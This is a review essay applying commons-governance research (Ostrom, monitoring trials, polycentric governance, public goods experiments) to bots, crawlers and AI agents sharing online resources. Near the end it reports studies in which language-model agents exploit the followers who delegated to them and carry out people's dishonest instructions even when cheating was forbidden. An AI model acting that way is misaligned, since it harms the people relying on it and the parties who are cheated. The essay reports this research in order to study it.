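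Rules suited to local conditions, and benefits in proportion to contributions, were common in successful cases of every kind and rare in unsuccessful ones. Graduated sanctions were the most important addition to these two, although they come near the bottom of the table above. Penalties may help a community much more when its members accept the rules than when they think the rules are senseless or unfair.

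Clear rules about who could use a resource mattered most where the resource moves, as tuna do, because boats are hard to watch across a large stretch of sea. Monitoring mattered more in forests and irrigation systems. On a canal, for example, a farmer at the tail end who gets no water can find out why by looking upstream.

If the principles work mainly in combination, a host that adopts only one, such as a noticeboard for disputes between bots, will probably gain little from it.

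### Norms and rules in the forest

The design principles describe institutions, so a researcher coding a case can find monitors and penalties and still not know what the users think of one another. Examples in the review by Cox and colleagues show how little formal penalties can reveal about a community. In Maharashtra, India, three communities had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the one that strictly applied them managed its forest well. In the Nkayi District of Zimbabwe, villagers who shared water preferred to spend their time reaching agreement rather than imposing penalties. The village that apparently did best was also known for its church groups, savings clubs and cheerful parties.

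Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, measured people's willingness to cooperate separately from their institutions. Members of 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia played a public goods game, in which players can keep money or put it into a shared pot that benefits everyone. A *conditional cooperator* puts in more when others do. The researchers compared each group's share of conditional cooperators with the condition of its forest and surveyed members about monitoring, which takes time and effort.

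Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had better forests. Monitoring was an important reason, since conditional cooperators used it to enforce cooperation. In the server example, full compliance required monitors who were motivated by more than reward, and the Ethiopian groups evidently had such people.

This is better evidence about norms than a collection of published cases, because the game measures cooperation without relying on anyone's account of the forest. But the groups were not random samples of cooperative and uncooperative people. Years of successful management may have taught members to trust one another, and that experience would then have influenced how they played. A willingness to match other people's contributions is also a general disposition, which makes a norm easier to sustain but is not itself a norm about how many trees one may cut.

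*The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management* examines whether groups that manage forests still need formal rules when their members already value cooperation. The groups achieved the best results when they had both rules on resource use and values that favour cooperation. The analysis adjusts for pre-existing differences and for the fact that people do not join groups at random, so it comes closer to a causal estimate than a simple comparison would.

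The result disagrees with the formula for the five operators, in which penalties and guilt were substitutes. In these forests, the two seem to depend on each other. That is plausible if people who are willing to cooperate want a rule to assure them that others will too, and if a rule has little effect until somebody is willing to enforce it.

The effect of norms is harder to state when they work only in combination with a rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forest gains ten young trees per hectare when a group has both the rule and the norms, and none when it has only one. Removing either would eliminate the whole gain, so the gain can't be divided into a share due to norms and a share due to the rule. The same may be true of bots that behave well on a wiki with both a considerate community and a strict approval process.

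### Randomised trials

Choosing at random which communities get an institution rules out reverse causation. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, did this for monitoring of groundwater in Brazil and Costa Rica, surface water in China, and forests in Liberia, Peru and Uganda. They introduced monitoring in 400 communities and collected data in another 347 for comparison.

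The programmes were as similar as local conditions allowed. According to Purohit's policy brief on the trials, partner organisations, usually charities, held workshops everywhere except China. They then helped to select and train local monitors, who were paid to report on the resource every month or quarter for at least a year. The communities heard the results at meetings or read them on fliers.

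Slough and colleagues pooled the six trials and found that monitoring reduced use of the resource and increased users' satisfaction and knowledge. They describe all three effects as modest. Use fell most where overuse had been most serious. Because the trials assigned the programme at random, neither the villagers' earlier enthusiasm nor the state of their forest can explain the difference.

Uptake of monitoring varied a good deal between sites. In five countries, at least 80% of the communities in the programme monitored their resource in every quarter of the year. In Brazil far fewer did, and the number fell as the year went on. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* found that communities were less likely to take up monitoring where it was hard to coordinate, either among the leaders or across the whole community. Groundwater is also hard to measure,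 unlike a felled tree.

The outcome most relevant to norms is stewardship, which the researchers measured by asking people about their norms against damaging the resource and their willingness to help protect it. According to Purohit, monitoring increased stewardship in Liberia, reduced it in Peru and had no consistent effect overall. The researchers attribute the contrast to each place's existing institutions. So monitoring can reduce overuse without strengthening the norms against it, and better behaviour does not prove that people's expectations have changed.

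Each programme in the trials combined several measures, including training and payments for monitors and information for residents, so their separate effects are unknown. The trials also lasted only a year, whereas some of Ostrom's cases lasted centuries. People can also respond to monitoring by harvesting elsewhere. In Uganda, forest loss increased outside the monitored areas, and the researchers tentatively concluded that some villagers had moved their cutting because they feared sanctions. Similarly, a crawler's operator could switch to a less closely monitored website.

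A more ambitious trial in Namibia had less encouraging results. *Cooperation of the commons* (2021) reports on a four-year programme that helped randomly chosen communities manage their cattle and grazing land together. Eight of thirteen measures of social life and behaviour showed large, lasting improvements. But the programme did not restore the land, make the cattle more productive or leave households better off, and some of its effects on these were negative. Two likely reasons are that the communities could not control grazing by herds from outside the programme and that the land was slow to respond.

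More recent evidence casts doubt on whether changing the formal rules is enough. *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (Doswald, Murat and Prowse, 2025) reviewed studies with strong causal designs from developing countries. Reforms of land rights had no statistically significant average effect on deforestation, income or stored carbon. Schemes that involved local people in managing the forest, and reforms that clarified communal or Indigenous rights, appeared to do better than government-issued land titles alone. There were few studies of each outcome, so this pattern needs further testing. Ostrom would have expected it, though, because a title does not give users a say in the rules or a way to enforce them.

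### Are operators like villagers?

None of these studies involved people who run software agents. How far their findings apply to operators depends on whether the conditions that help villagers cooperate also exist online.

One such condition is repeated contact. People who share a canal see each other often and can complain early. Agents may meet even more often, but their operators may not. FrescoBot and Mathbot kept clashing for two and a half years before somebody raised the matter. A norm needs contact between people who can approve or disapprove of each other, so the number of times two agents have met is weak evidence of whether one could develop.

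In a Peruvian irrigation system that Cox and colleagues describe, farmers water one section of land at a time. This saves water and lets everyone see who is irrigating, so monitoring takes almost no effort. Wikipedia's public edit history also makes monitoring easier. A web server's log can be just as detailed, but normally only the host can read it, so the operator of one crawler can't tell whether others are holding back. A conditional cooperator, who holds back only if others do, therefore has little reason to do so. A host could publish how much traffic each crawler causes, but this would help only if operators identified their crawlers honestly.

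A farmer cannot easily leave an irrigation system, because a field cannot be moved to another canal. Cox and colleagues report that dependence on a resource makes its management more robust, and that cooperation is often weaker where people have links to towns and markets, perhaps because they have other ways to earn a living. A Wikipedia editor who runs a bot also has a reason to stay, because a reputation built up over years counts for little on another site. A crawler's operator depends less on a website, because it can copy the site and needs to return only when the copy is out of date. An AI agent that compares prices for its user may never visit the same shop twice.

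Some critics think a more basic condition underlies the design principles. Cox and colleagues cite Singleton and Taylor, who argued that Ostrom's successful groups were all communities of "mutually vulnerable actors". Two bot operators on the same wiki are mutually vulnerable because each can revert the other's bot or object to its next task. The operator of an outside crawler can slow a website for its readers, but the readers have no comparable way to affect the operator.

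Overgrazed land may take years to recover, if it recovers at all, while an overloaded server usually works again soon after the requests stop, and an editor can restore deleted text in seconds. Restraint therefore brings benefits quickly. Fast recovery also makes experiments easier, since a host could randomly assign different limits or notices to operators and compare the results within weeks.

But a quick recovery does not keep newcomers out. Server capacity stays in one place, as a forest does, so Baggio and colleagues' findings would favour monitoring over boundaries. Its users, however, can arrive from anywhere. The host of a public website therefore resembles the Namibian communities, whose members learned to manage their grazing together while other people's cattle kept eating the grass.

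## Studies of governance with many centres of authority

Agents often cross the boundaries between communities, as the outside herds in Namibia did. A crawler may visit thousands of websites, each with its own owner and limits, and one bot may edit several self-governing Wikipedias.

Research on how separate authorities deal with one another began with American cities. Reformers called the patchwork of small municipalities around each big city "organized chaos" and wanted a single dominant government. Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) replied that the patchwork might work as a *polycentric* system, with many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of one another. They left open whether any particular city worked this way. In their view, the centres form a system only to the extent that they take one another into account, by competing, cooperating, making contracts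 or turning to a central body to settle conflicts.

Polycentric governance differs from fragmentation in that the centres of authority take account of one another. Two wikis with different bot rules are only fragmented if neither knows what the other does. They become more polycentric if each checks a bot's record on the other before approving it, and if both accept the same body's ruling when a bot damages both. Centres of authority may also overlap, since a bot's operator can answer both to a wiki's editors and to the foundation that owns the servers.

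Elinor Ostrom built the idea into her eighth design principle, nested enterprises, and put "polycentric governance" in the subtitle of her 2009 Nobel lecture. In the lecture, she described three advantages of having many local governments: smaller cities monitor performance better, dissatisfied residents can move elsewhere, and a community can change its supplier if a service is poor.

### Small and large police departments

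Reformers also wanted to merge small police departments into large ones. From 1970, researchers at Indiana University tested whether this would improve policing. They surveyed residents of neighbourhoods that had similar incomes, housing and racial composition but were served by police departments of different sizes. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) brings together the results.

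A study in Indianapolis compared three independent towns, each with 18 to 25 police officers, with three adjacent neighbourhoods served by the city's force of more than 1,100. The city force did no better than the small ones on any measure. Residents of the city neighbourhoods were more often victims of crime, got help less often and waited longer for it. However, the towns spent $12.76 per resident, compared with an estimated $10.72 in the city neighbourhoods, so higher spending may explain the towns' better service.

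Studies in Grand Rapids and Nashville also favoured the small departments. Within each matched set of neighbourhoods, police stopped residents at almost the same rate, which counts against the idea that small departments win approval by being lenient.

In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, Ostrom and Whitaker discuss the objection that local control is worth little to poor communities if they don't have enough money. They compared two poor, black villages near Chicago with three similar neighbourhoods in the city. Chicago spent about 14 times as much per resident on policing as the villages did, but residents of the city neighbourhoods reported no better experiences with their police and rated them somewhat lower.

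The largest of these comparisons covered 44 neighbourhoods around St. Louis. For each measure, the table gives the percentage of neighbourhoods that did better than the average.

| Measure | 10 officers or fewer | 11 to 76 officers | 436 or 2,200 officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer residents were victims of crime | 78 | 42 | 45 |
| More residents received help | 33 | 67 | 36 |
| More residents said police came very rapidly | 33 | 79 | 9 |
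| More residents rated the police outstanding | 44 | 67 | 9 |
| Fewer residents knew someone the police had mistreated | 44 | 46 | 63 |

Medium-sized departments did best on several measures, and large ones did best on mistreatment. Small size is therefore not always an advantage, though the results give little support to merging all departments into one.

They are also better evidence about size than about polycentricity, because a small department may do well without any links to its neighbours. Whitaker and colleagues also report a reanalysis of a national survey, based on the number of police jurisdictions in each metropolitan area. Service was better in areas with more jurisdictions per 100,000 residents, but this advantage disappeared, and in part reversed, when the researchers used the total number of jurisdictions instead.

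Later work on 80 metropolitan areas came closer to the theory. Departments rarely duplicated one another's services. Areas with many departments on patrol were more efficient, and so were areas where only a few agencies ran the radio systems and crime laboratories. This suggests that different tasks suit different scales. Wiki communities could similarly each judge their own bots but share one system for detecting overloaded servers.

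Local control is also hard to introduce from above. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) reports that community policing, which many departments later adopted, was generally ineffective, and attributes this to strategic interaction among federal, state and local bodies. A formally independent local centre may still adapt its conduct to suit a more powerful one.

### Groundwater in southern California

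The groundwater studies show more of how the centres interact. As a graduate student, Elinor Ostrom followed a coastal basin whose users pumped so much water that the sea began to seep in. Water companies, city utilities, oil companies and residents discussed the problem at the monthly meetings of a private association. They also took one another to court and asked the legislature, then the voters, to create a district to replenish the basin. No single body handled the whole problem. An association can keep people talking but, unlike a court, cannot bind those who refuse to agree.

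Her student William Blomquist later examined eight basins in the region. In seven, users went to court to define their pumping rights, and in the eighth the legislature created a special district. Blomquist considered the court settlements an effective form of self-organisation, in which the users worked out much of the arrangement and the court made it binding.

The settlements have also changed over time. *The role of adjudications in groundwater governance and management* (Maven's Notebook, 2017) reports a talk in which Blomquist described a move away from permanently fixing a basin's safe yield, the amount that users can pump each year without depleting it. The parties can also return to court when disputes arise or new information appears. UCLA describes Los Angeles groundwater governance as polycentric and successful at adapting, but warns that pumping and storage rights fixed decades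 ago limit how much water the parties can store for droughts.

*An Evaluation of California's Adjudicated Groundwater Basins* (Langridge, Brown and colleagues, 2016) re-examined the basins that courts had settled. UC Santa Cruz reports that Langridge's team found small users and disadvantaged communities were rarely included. Some basins did not calculate or use a safe yield, and few addressed accumulated overpumping. The settlements mostly served the parties to the case, though other people also depend on the basins. An agreement between large crawler companies could similarly leave out small operators and readers.

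### The case against many centres

Reviews of environmental governance report mixed results for polycentric governance. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, found ample evidence of both its benefits and its problems, but little to explain why it works in one place and fails in another. Most of the studies they reviewed covered two years or less, which is a serious weakness because a main argument for having many centres is that they learn and adapt over time. Some case studies also assumed, without testing, that polycentric governance would have good results. By contrast, Dalimunthe, Santosa and colleagues (2026), in *The governance paradox*, ask why polycentric systems have not reduced the vulnerability of cities in the global south.

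Morrison and colleagues argued in 2019 that research on polycentric governance had paid too little attention to inequalities of power between the centres. A formally independent centre has little real independence if another controls the money or servers it needs. *Polycentric climate governance*, a review of research on climate policy, found that national governments remained important even in systems with many local initiatives, and that the literature offered less insight into power.

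Coordination also takes time. If 20 communities settle their differences in pairs, they need 190 separate arrangements, whereas a common forum needs only 20 links, one to each community. The forum then becomes a powerful centre itself, which brings back the first problem.

When several centres share authority, each can blame another for a failure. Suppose a wiki approves a bot, a company hosts it and a foundation owns the server it overloads. All three have some power to prevent the damage, but perhaps none of them will feel responsible for it.

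Defenders reply that critics often judge systems that have many centres but lack the conditions they need to work. In 2019 Carlisle and Gruby defined a polycentric system by its attributes, which are autonomous centres that take account of one another. They distinguished these from enabling conditions, the further institutional features such a system needs to manage a commons well. Baldwin and colleagues list more dimensions, including shared overarching institutions and ease of entry and exit for centres.

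The distinction is useful, but researchers could misuse it by looking for a missing condition only after a system has failed. They would probably find one, and no failure would ever count against the theory. Some scholars even make effective coordination part of the definition, which means that a system that fails to coordinate does not count as polycentric. A fair test requires researchers to specify the conditions before they look at the outcome.

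### When norms work inside communities but not between them

The earlier example of five operators and one server shows why the link between centres matters. Suppose three of the operators belong to one community and two to another. Each community has a norm that maximises its members' joint payoff, and all of them follow it.

If the other community sends *b* requests in total, a community that sends *a* earns *a*(120 − *b* − *a*), which is highest at *a* = (120 − *b*)/2. When both communities maximise their own earnings, each sends 40 requests. The total is 80, although 60 would be best for the five operators together. With *k* communities, the total is 120*k*/(*k* + 1).

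| Communities | Total rate | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 80 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 90 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 96 | 2,304 |
| 5, with one operator in each | 100 | 2,000 |

The norms still help, since two communities together earn 3,200, compared with 2,000 for five selfish operators. But a researcher who studied either community alone would find full compliance with its norms and might miss the waste. The two communities face the same social dilemma with each other that their members have solved among themselves.

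An operator can also gain by leaving its community. With two communities, each earns 1,600, or about 533 for each of the larger one's three members. If one of those three leaves and forms a community of one, the three communities earn 900 each. The operator who left keeps the whole 900, while everyone else gets 450. This illustrates the worry that operators will move to the centre that requires the least restraint.

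Easy exit can therefore either improve a community's rules or weaken them. Residents who leave a town with bad policing push it to improve a service that was failing them. An operator who leaves a community with a strict rate limit escapes a restraint that mainly benefited others, which pushes the community to relax the limit.

A joint limit of 60 would remove the waste, but the communities would have to agree on how to divide it. Equal shares of 12 requests would give each operator 720. Members of the smaller community already earn 800 each, so they would refuse. They might accept 27 of the 60 requests, which would give them 810 each and leave the other three operators with 660 each. Everyone would gain, though the smaller community would get more per person because it would lose less if the two failed to agree. The two communities would then have to monitor the limit, for the same reasons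 that individual operators would.

Conventions are easier to link. For example, the two language-model copies with different driving conventions could have cleared the road if either had known to switch. Separate communities can often solve such problems with a public list of local conventions or with shared infrastructure such as Wikidata. Independent networks on the internet also use common conventions to exchange traffic.

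The theory thus predicts that strong norms within communities will do little to prevent waste between them unless the communities share a convention, a rule or a way to settle disputes. Researchers could test this by following agents that cross between two communities and checking whether conflict falls after the communities adopt one of these, while the norms within each community stay the same.

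### Proposals for AI agents

Most proposals for polycentric governance of AI agents have not been tested in this way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes settings by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may run all the agents, several organisations may run them under common rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority.

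Reid and colleagues describe polycentric governance in open settings as something operators choose to join. The operators' agents would connect to shared services, such as identity registries, find other agents that follow the same standard, and verify that they do. Reid and colleagues consider this infrastructure "largely immature". They also warn that if agents rate one another's reliability, a group of them could inflate or poison the ratings, and nobody would be responsible for the resulting score.

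Even where organisations accept common rules, each may see everything its own agents do and still miss a harmful pattern that spans all the organisations' agents, as with the two communities that share a server. Reid and colleagues propose shared incident reports and monitoring of the whole population of agents. They identify who could act on each risk, but they do not test whether these measures work.

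Other proposals are more theoretical. Harré expects separate centres to find suitable rules faster, because each can experiment, and to be harder for one interest to capture. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) would divide oversight among developers, the organisations that deploy AI, regulators and the public. *Governance by Design* (2026) compares Ostrom's principles with a scheme of 16 functions that an internet-wide society of agents would need. The principles cover eight of these functions, but none in the group concerned with maintaining shared values, a category from Talcott Parsons's sociology. If that is right, a host could adopt all of Ostrom's principles and still have no means of passing its norms on to newcomers.

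*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) reports data from simulations in which agents choose whether to follow a leader, or centre. The centre and its followers split a fixed loss of 1 per round equally, so each member of a group of *m* loses 1/*m*. A follower also loses 0.6 per round by giving up control. Following an honest centre is therefore worthwhile only if the reduction from sharing the loss, 1 − 1/*m*, is at least 0.6, which requires a group of three or more.

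A centre can also exploit a follower and take 0.4 per round, but the follower leaves after five rounds. In a group of *m*, the centre's share of the cost then rises from 1/*m* to 1/(*m* − 1). This increase of 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) is 1/6 in a group of three but only 1/56 in a group of eight. If the discount factor is 0.99 and nobody replaces the lost follower, the threat of departure deters exploitation only in groups of up to seven. Thirty agents would therefore need at least five centres for all of them to be in groups that small.

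Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran this game ten times with 30 agents, all using GPT-6 Luna, a small language model. In 117 of 200 periods, at least two groups had between three and seven members, but group sizes kept changing. Some groups grew to 14 members, lost members after exploiting them and then recruited again. In the five runs that began with a single centre, centres took 104.4% of the gains from sharing costs, which left their followers slightly worse off than if they had stayed independent. In the runs that began without a centre, centres took 91.9% of the gains.

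This simulation tests how far the freedom to leave can restrain a centre, because its communities had no norms of their own and no body to settle disputes between them. That freedom restrained centres only weakly, partly because they could often find new followers. When the researchers put the larger model GPT-6 Sol in 1,988 of the same situations, it began new exploitation in 41.8% of them, compared with 31.8% for Luna. Where only Sol chose to exploit, its written explanations mostly emphasised that others would soon replace the followers who left, while Luna's emphasised the lasting rise in costs. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not reveal what caused the choices, but the reasoning in Sol's explanations is sound whenever replacements are easy to find.

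## Laboratory experiments with people and with agents they instruct

A norm among operators can improve how agents share a server only if groups with the norm do better than groups without it under the same rules, and if people follow the norm when they instruct an agent as well as when they act for themselves. Laboratory experiments can test both conditions because experimenters set the rules and payoffs and can change one thing at a time.

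### Talking and fining in a commons game

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) compared groups whose members could talk, fine one another, or do both. In each round of the basic game, each of eight players divided their tokens between a safe investment and a common pool. A token paid 5 cents in the safe investment and 23 cents in the pool, minus a quarter of a cent for every token the group put there.

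If the players put a total of *X* tokens into the pool, together they earn *X*(18 − *X*/4) cents more than the safe investment would have paid. This is the server example with different numbers. The extra earnings peak at 324 cents when *X* is 36. Selfish players put in 8 tokens each, or 64 in total, and earn 128 cents extra, about 40% of the maximum. If the total exceeds 72 tokens, they earn less than the safe investment would have paid.

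Some groups had 10 tokens per player in each round and others had 25. Selfish players would put in 8 either way, but with 25 tokens one person can do much more harm. If seven players keep to the optimum, an eighth with 25 tokens gains most by putting in about 20, which cuts the others' extra earnings by 44%. With 10 tokens, the eighth can cut those earnings by at most 15%.

The efficiency figures below, which Ostrom reports, are extra earnings as a percentage of the maximum.

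| What the players could do | Tokens per player | Efficiency | Decisions that broke an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 10 | 37% | |
| Neither talk nor fine | 25 | −3% | |
| Talk before every round | 10 | Close to 100% | 5% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fine one another | 25 | 39%, but no gain after the cost of fining | |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fining | |
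| Agree on their own fines (four groups that did) | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Agree on their own fines (two groups that did not) | 25 | 56% | 42% |

Talking did not change anyone's payoffs, and players still made their decisions in private. After each round they learned the total in the pool but not who had put in too much. They could respond to a broken promise only by complaining to the whole group, and an angry remark about an unnamed "scumbucket" was often enough to make the offender keep the promise again.

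Fines did poorly when players could not talk, although players were willing to pay to impose them. Most fines hit people who had put too much into the pool. A few fined players took blind revenge on those who had put in the least, whom they suspected of fining them. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, concluded that people even tend to overuse costly sanctions.

The four groups that agreed on their own fines did best, but they may have been more cooperative to begin with. The experimenters did not decide which groups would reach an agreement, and two did not. This weakens the evidence that agreeing on fines improved the results.

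Part of the effect of talking may come from arithmetic rather than norms, since discussion also helps players work out how many tokens they should put in. In an experiment by Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis in rural Colombia, which Ostrom describes, villagers who used local forests decided how many months a year to spend gathering wood. Some groups could talk. Others had a rule that set the best harvest for them, and each villager had a 1 in 16 chance per round of facing an inspection and a possible penalty. The groups that talked earned more, so knowing the best harvest was not enough to do as well. However, the experimenters think the imposed rule also made people more selfish, in which case the comparison exaggerates the effect of talking itself.

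*Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (Bochet, Page and Putterman, 2002) found that communication raised contributions to a public good more than punishment did, and that only communication raised earnings after the cost of punishing was deducted. Rocco and Warglien repeated the commons game and found that messages sent by computer improved cooperation less than face-to-face meetings did. This is discouraging for bot operators, who mostly know one another through discussion pages.

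### What two outsiders can do

Schmitt, Swope and Walker changed the commons game so that only six of the eight players could talk. In one version, the other two were computer programs that put in a random number of tokens between 4 and 12. The six knew this, and once they could talk, efficiency rose from −9.4% to 68.5%. In another version, the other two were people who could put in as many tokens as they liked, and efficiency rose only from −12.3% to 6.1%.

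The outsiders did harm partly by making it hard for the six insiders to detect cheating among themselves. When the pool held more tokens than planned, they couldn't tell whether an outsider had taken more or one of their own had cheated. With human outsiders, the six reached an agreement in only 31% of rounds and broke it half the time. With the random programs, they reached one in 64% of rounds and broke it about 15% of the time. When human outsiders were limited to between 4 and 12 tokens, the six almost always agreed, and efficiency reached 80.4%.

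Only three groups played the version with unrestricted outsiders, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But the setup resembles a website whose regular operators know one another while unknown crawlers come and go. The result suggests that a host could protect a norm among insiders by capping what outsiders can take, even if it cannot persuade them to follow the norm.

Besides norms, inspections and fines can also produce a good result. Casari and Plott tested a system that villages in the Italian Alps had used for centuries, in which anyone who caught a rule-breaker kept part of the fine. Their players could not talk, but they could pay to inspect one another's decisions and collect a fine for any excess. With high fines, efficiency was 94%, or 77% after subtracting the cost of inspections, compared with 28.4% in a similar game with no inspections. Some players seemed spiteful, and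 under this system their spite helped enforce the rules. A host who pays people to report badly behaved crawlers could likewise do well without much goodwill among operators.

### One punishment game in sixteen places

Unlike the experiments above, *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) compared different societies under the same rules, with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 places from Boston to Muscat. Groups of four strangers played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player had 20 tokens and could put any number into a group project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens but the group gained. Each player earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed.

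The groups played this game with and without punishment. With punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to ten deduction points. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Nobody learned who had punished them.

The table shows the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the 16 places.

| Place | Without punishment | With punishment |
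|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston, but with punishment the Boston students contributed almost twice as much as those in Muscat. Students in Melbourne contributed the least without punishment but did well with it. A group's cooperation under one set of rules is therefore a poor guide to its cooperation under another.

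The main reason was that places differed in how much *antisocial punishment* they had, meaning punishment of people who contributed as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in Muscat and Athens players punished high contributors about as hard as low ones. Players everywhere punished those who contributed less than they did, and this varied only slightly between places. The more antisocial punishment there was in a place, the less people contributed (rank correlation −0.90).

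Punishing contributors is so destructive because it offsets the penalty for free riding. A player who contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens saves 12, and four deduction points, at 3 tokens each, cancel that gain exactly. But if full contributors also receive points, only the difference deters free riding. Suppose free riders expect five points and full contributors expect two. Free riding then costs only three extra points, or 9 tokens, so it still earns 3 tokens more than contributing, even though the group spends a lot on punishment and punishes free riders most.

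Revenge explains part of the pattern. In the pooled data from all the places, players who were punished more in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some people dislike looking bad next to a generous player, or that players in some societies treated the strangers in their group as outsiders.

This game is the clearest case of one mechanism having different results in different societies. The behaviour of Wikipedia's bots could also be explained by agent design, infrastructure, incentives or faulty measurement. In this game, the software and token payoffs were the same everywhere, the players were similar in age and background, and the computer recorded every contribution exactly. The remaining explanation is what the players brought with them. Yasseri's claim about technology and culture is true of this game, at least when the players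 are people.

Showing that norms caused these differences is harder. Herrmann and colleagues used national surveys that asked how justifiable people find tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. In countries where people condemned these more strongly, players punished free riders harder and cooperators less. Players also punished cooperators less in countries with a stronger rule of law, and each measure still predicted this when the researchers included both. But the survey respondents were not the players. Countries also differ in many ways besides norms, and 16 places are too few to separate the effects of them all.

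Other games show smaller differences between countries, or differences that depend on the players' roles. Ostrom reports two examples from the *trust game*, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Buchan, Croson and Johnson found no clear difference between countries in either amount among 188 people from China, Japan, Korea and the United States. Koford ran the game in Bulgaria, where students trusted each other about as much as American students had. But when he called some of them employers and others workers, the workers made little effort, even for higher wages. In the same kind of experiment, Swiss workers had tried harder when paid more.

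Koford's explanation is that Bulgarian students trusted fellow students but not people in authority. If he is right, calling a country cooperative or uncooperative is too crude. A wiki's editors might similarly restrain their bots for one another's sake but ignore a limit set by the company that runs the servers.

### What people tell their machines to do

A norm that changes what people do may not change what their agents do. Early evidence suggests that habits can carry over. Players in the commons game described their rules of thumb to the researchers, such as putting more into the pool whenever the last round had paid over 5 cents a token. In 1997 Peter Deadman programmed software agents with rules like these, and the agents overused the pool much as the people had, in the same cycles of overuse and cutting back. However, Deadman wrote the instructions himself, and players writing their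 own might have chosen something better or worse than their usual behaviour.

People may instruct machines to cooperate more than they would themselves. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) describes experiments by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch, in which 1,225 volunteers faced a social dilemma involving autonomous vehicles. According to the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, people programmed their vehicles to act more cooperatively than they did when driving themselves. This surprised the researchers, who had expected more selfishness because of earlier work on people who act through human intermediaries.

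They think that programming a machine in advance makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent, so people give more thought to wider goals. Among the five operators, one who watches the server live sees spare capacity and a quick gain of 576, while one who sets a crawler's rate for the next month is choosing a policy. But a purely selfish operator might also choose restraint as a policy, because the others will have time to respond to a high rate. Programming in advance could therefore increase cooperation by bringing norms to mind, or just by making people think further ahead, which would help even in a community with no norms.

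Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, also found that people cooperated more when an agent played for them. In a *collective-risk dilemma*, a group must raise a certain sum or risk losing what its members have kept. Suppose, for illustration, that six people have 40 units each and must raise 120. If they fall short, each has a 90% chance of losing everything left. If the other five give 20 each, a player who gives 20 keeps 20, while a player who gives nothing can expect to keep only 4. But if the others give nothing, one player can't reach the target alone, so any contribution is wasted.

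This makes the game partly a coordination problem, in which each player wants to contribute as long as the others will. An agent could help because it follows its instructions to the end, while its owner might get discouraged partway through. This would help less in a pure social dilemma like the server example.

Domingos and colleagues also found that people expected agents to contribute less than humans. This belief could undo some of the benefit, because a conditional cooperator who expects other people's agents to be selfish has a reason to make their own agent selfish too, even if every agent would otherwise have contributed.

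### Cheating through a machine

Delegation can also make people less honest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues had people instruct machines in tasks where they could earn more by lying. People asked for more cheating when they could give the machine a broad goal, or train it on examples, than when they had to tell it precisely what to do. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest ones. Forbidding the specific form of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not stop it.

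Delegation can make people both more cooperative and more dishonest, possibly because selfish choices harm different people in the two kinds of experiment. In the vehicle and collective-risk games, a selfish instruction hurts the other players, who are in the same position as the person giving it. In a typical cheating task, the loser is the experimenter, whom participants may not regard as a member of their group. Crawler operators could make the same distinction, restraining their crawlers for one another's sake while ignoring a website's owner.

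The form of the instruction may matter as much. People who have to write "report a six whatever the die shows" must admit to themselves that they are asking for a lie, while those who write "maximise profit" can leave the lie to the machine. Programming a vehicle's choice in advance is more like the explicit instruction, since people have to decide what the vehicle should do. This explanation would fit both sets of results, but confirming it would require an experiment that varies the task and the form of instruction together.

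If this is right, it matters a good deal for newer agents. An operator who sets a crawler to 12 pages a minute has chosen a rate that others can question, but one who asks a language-model agent to collect a shop's prices as quickly as possible may never have thought about the server. A host could at least make operators decide on a maximum rate by requiring them to state one before their agents get access.

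### How people treat other people's agents

Operators also have to decide how their agents should treat other operators' agents, and it seems to matter whether they know that a person benefits from what the other agent earns. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an online experiment with 1,198 participants. Those who knew that a human would receive the machine's earnings showed much more concern for its payoff, and returned favours more, than those who knew that nobody would benefit. Participants who learned nothing about the machine's payoff showed little concern for it.

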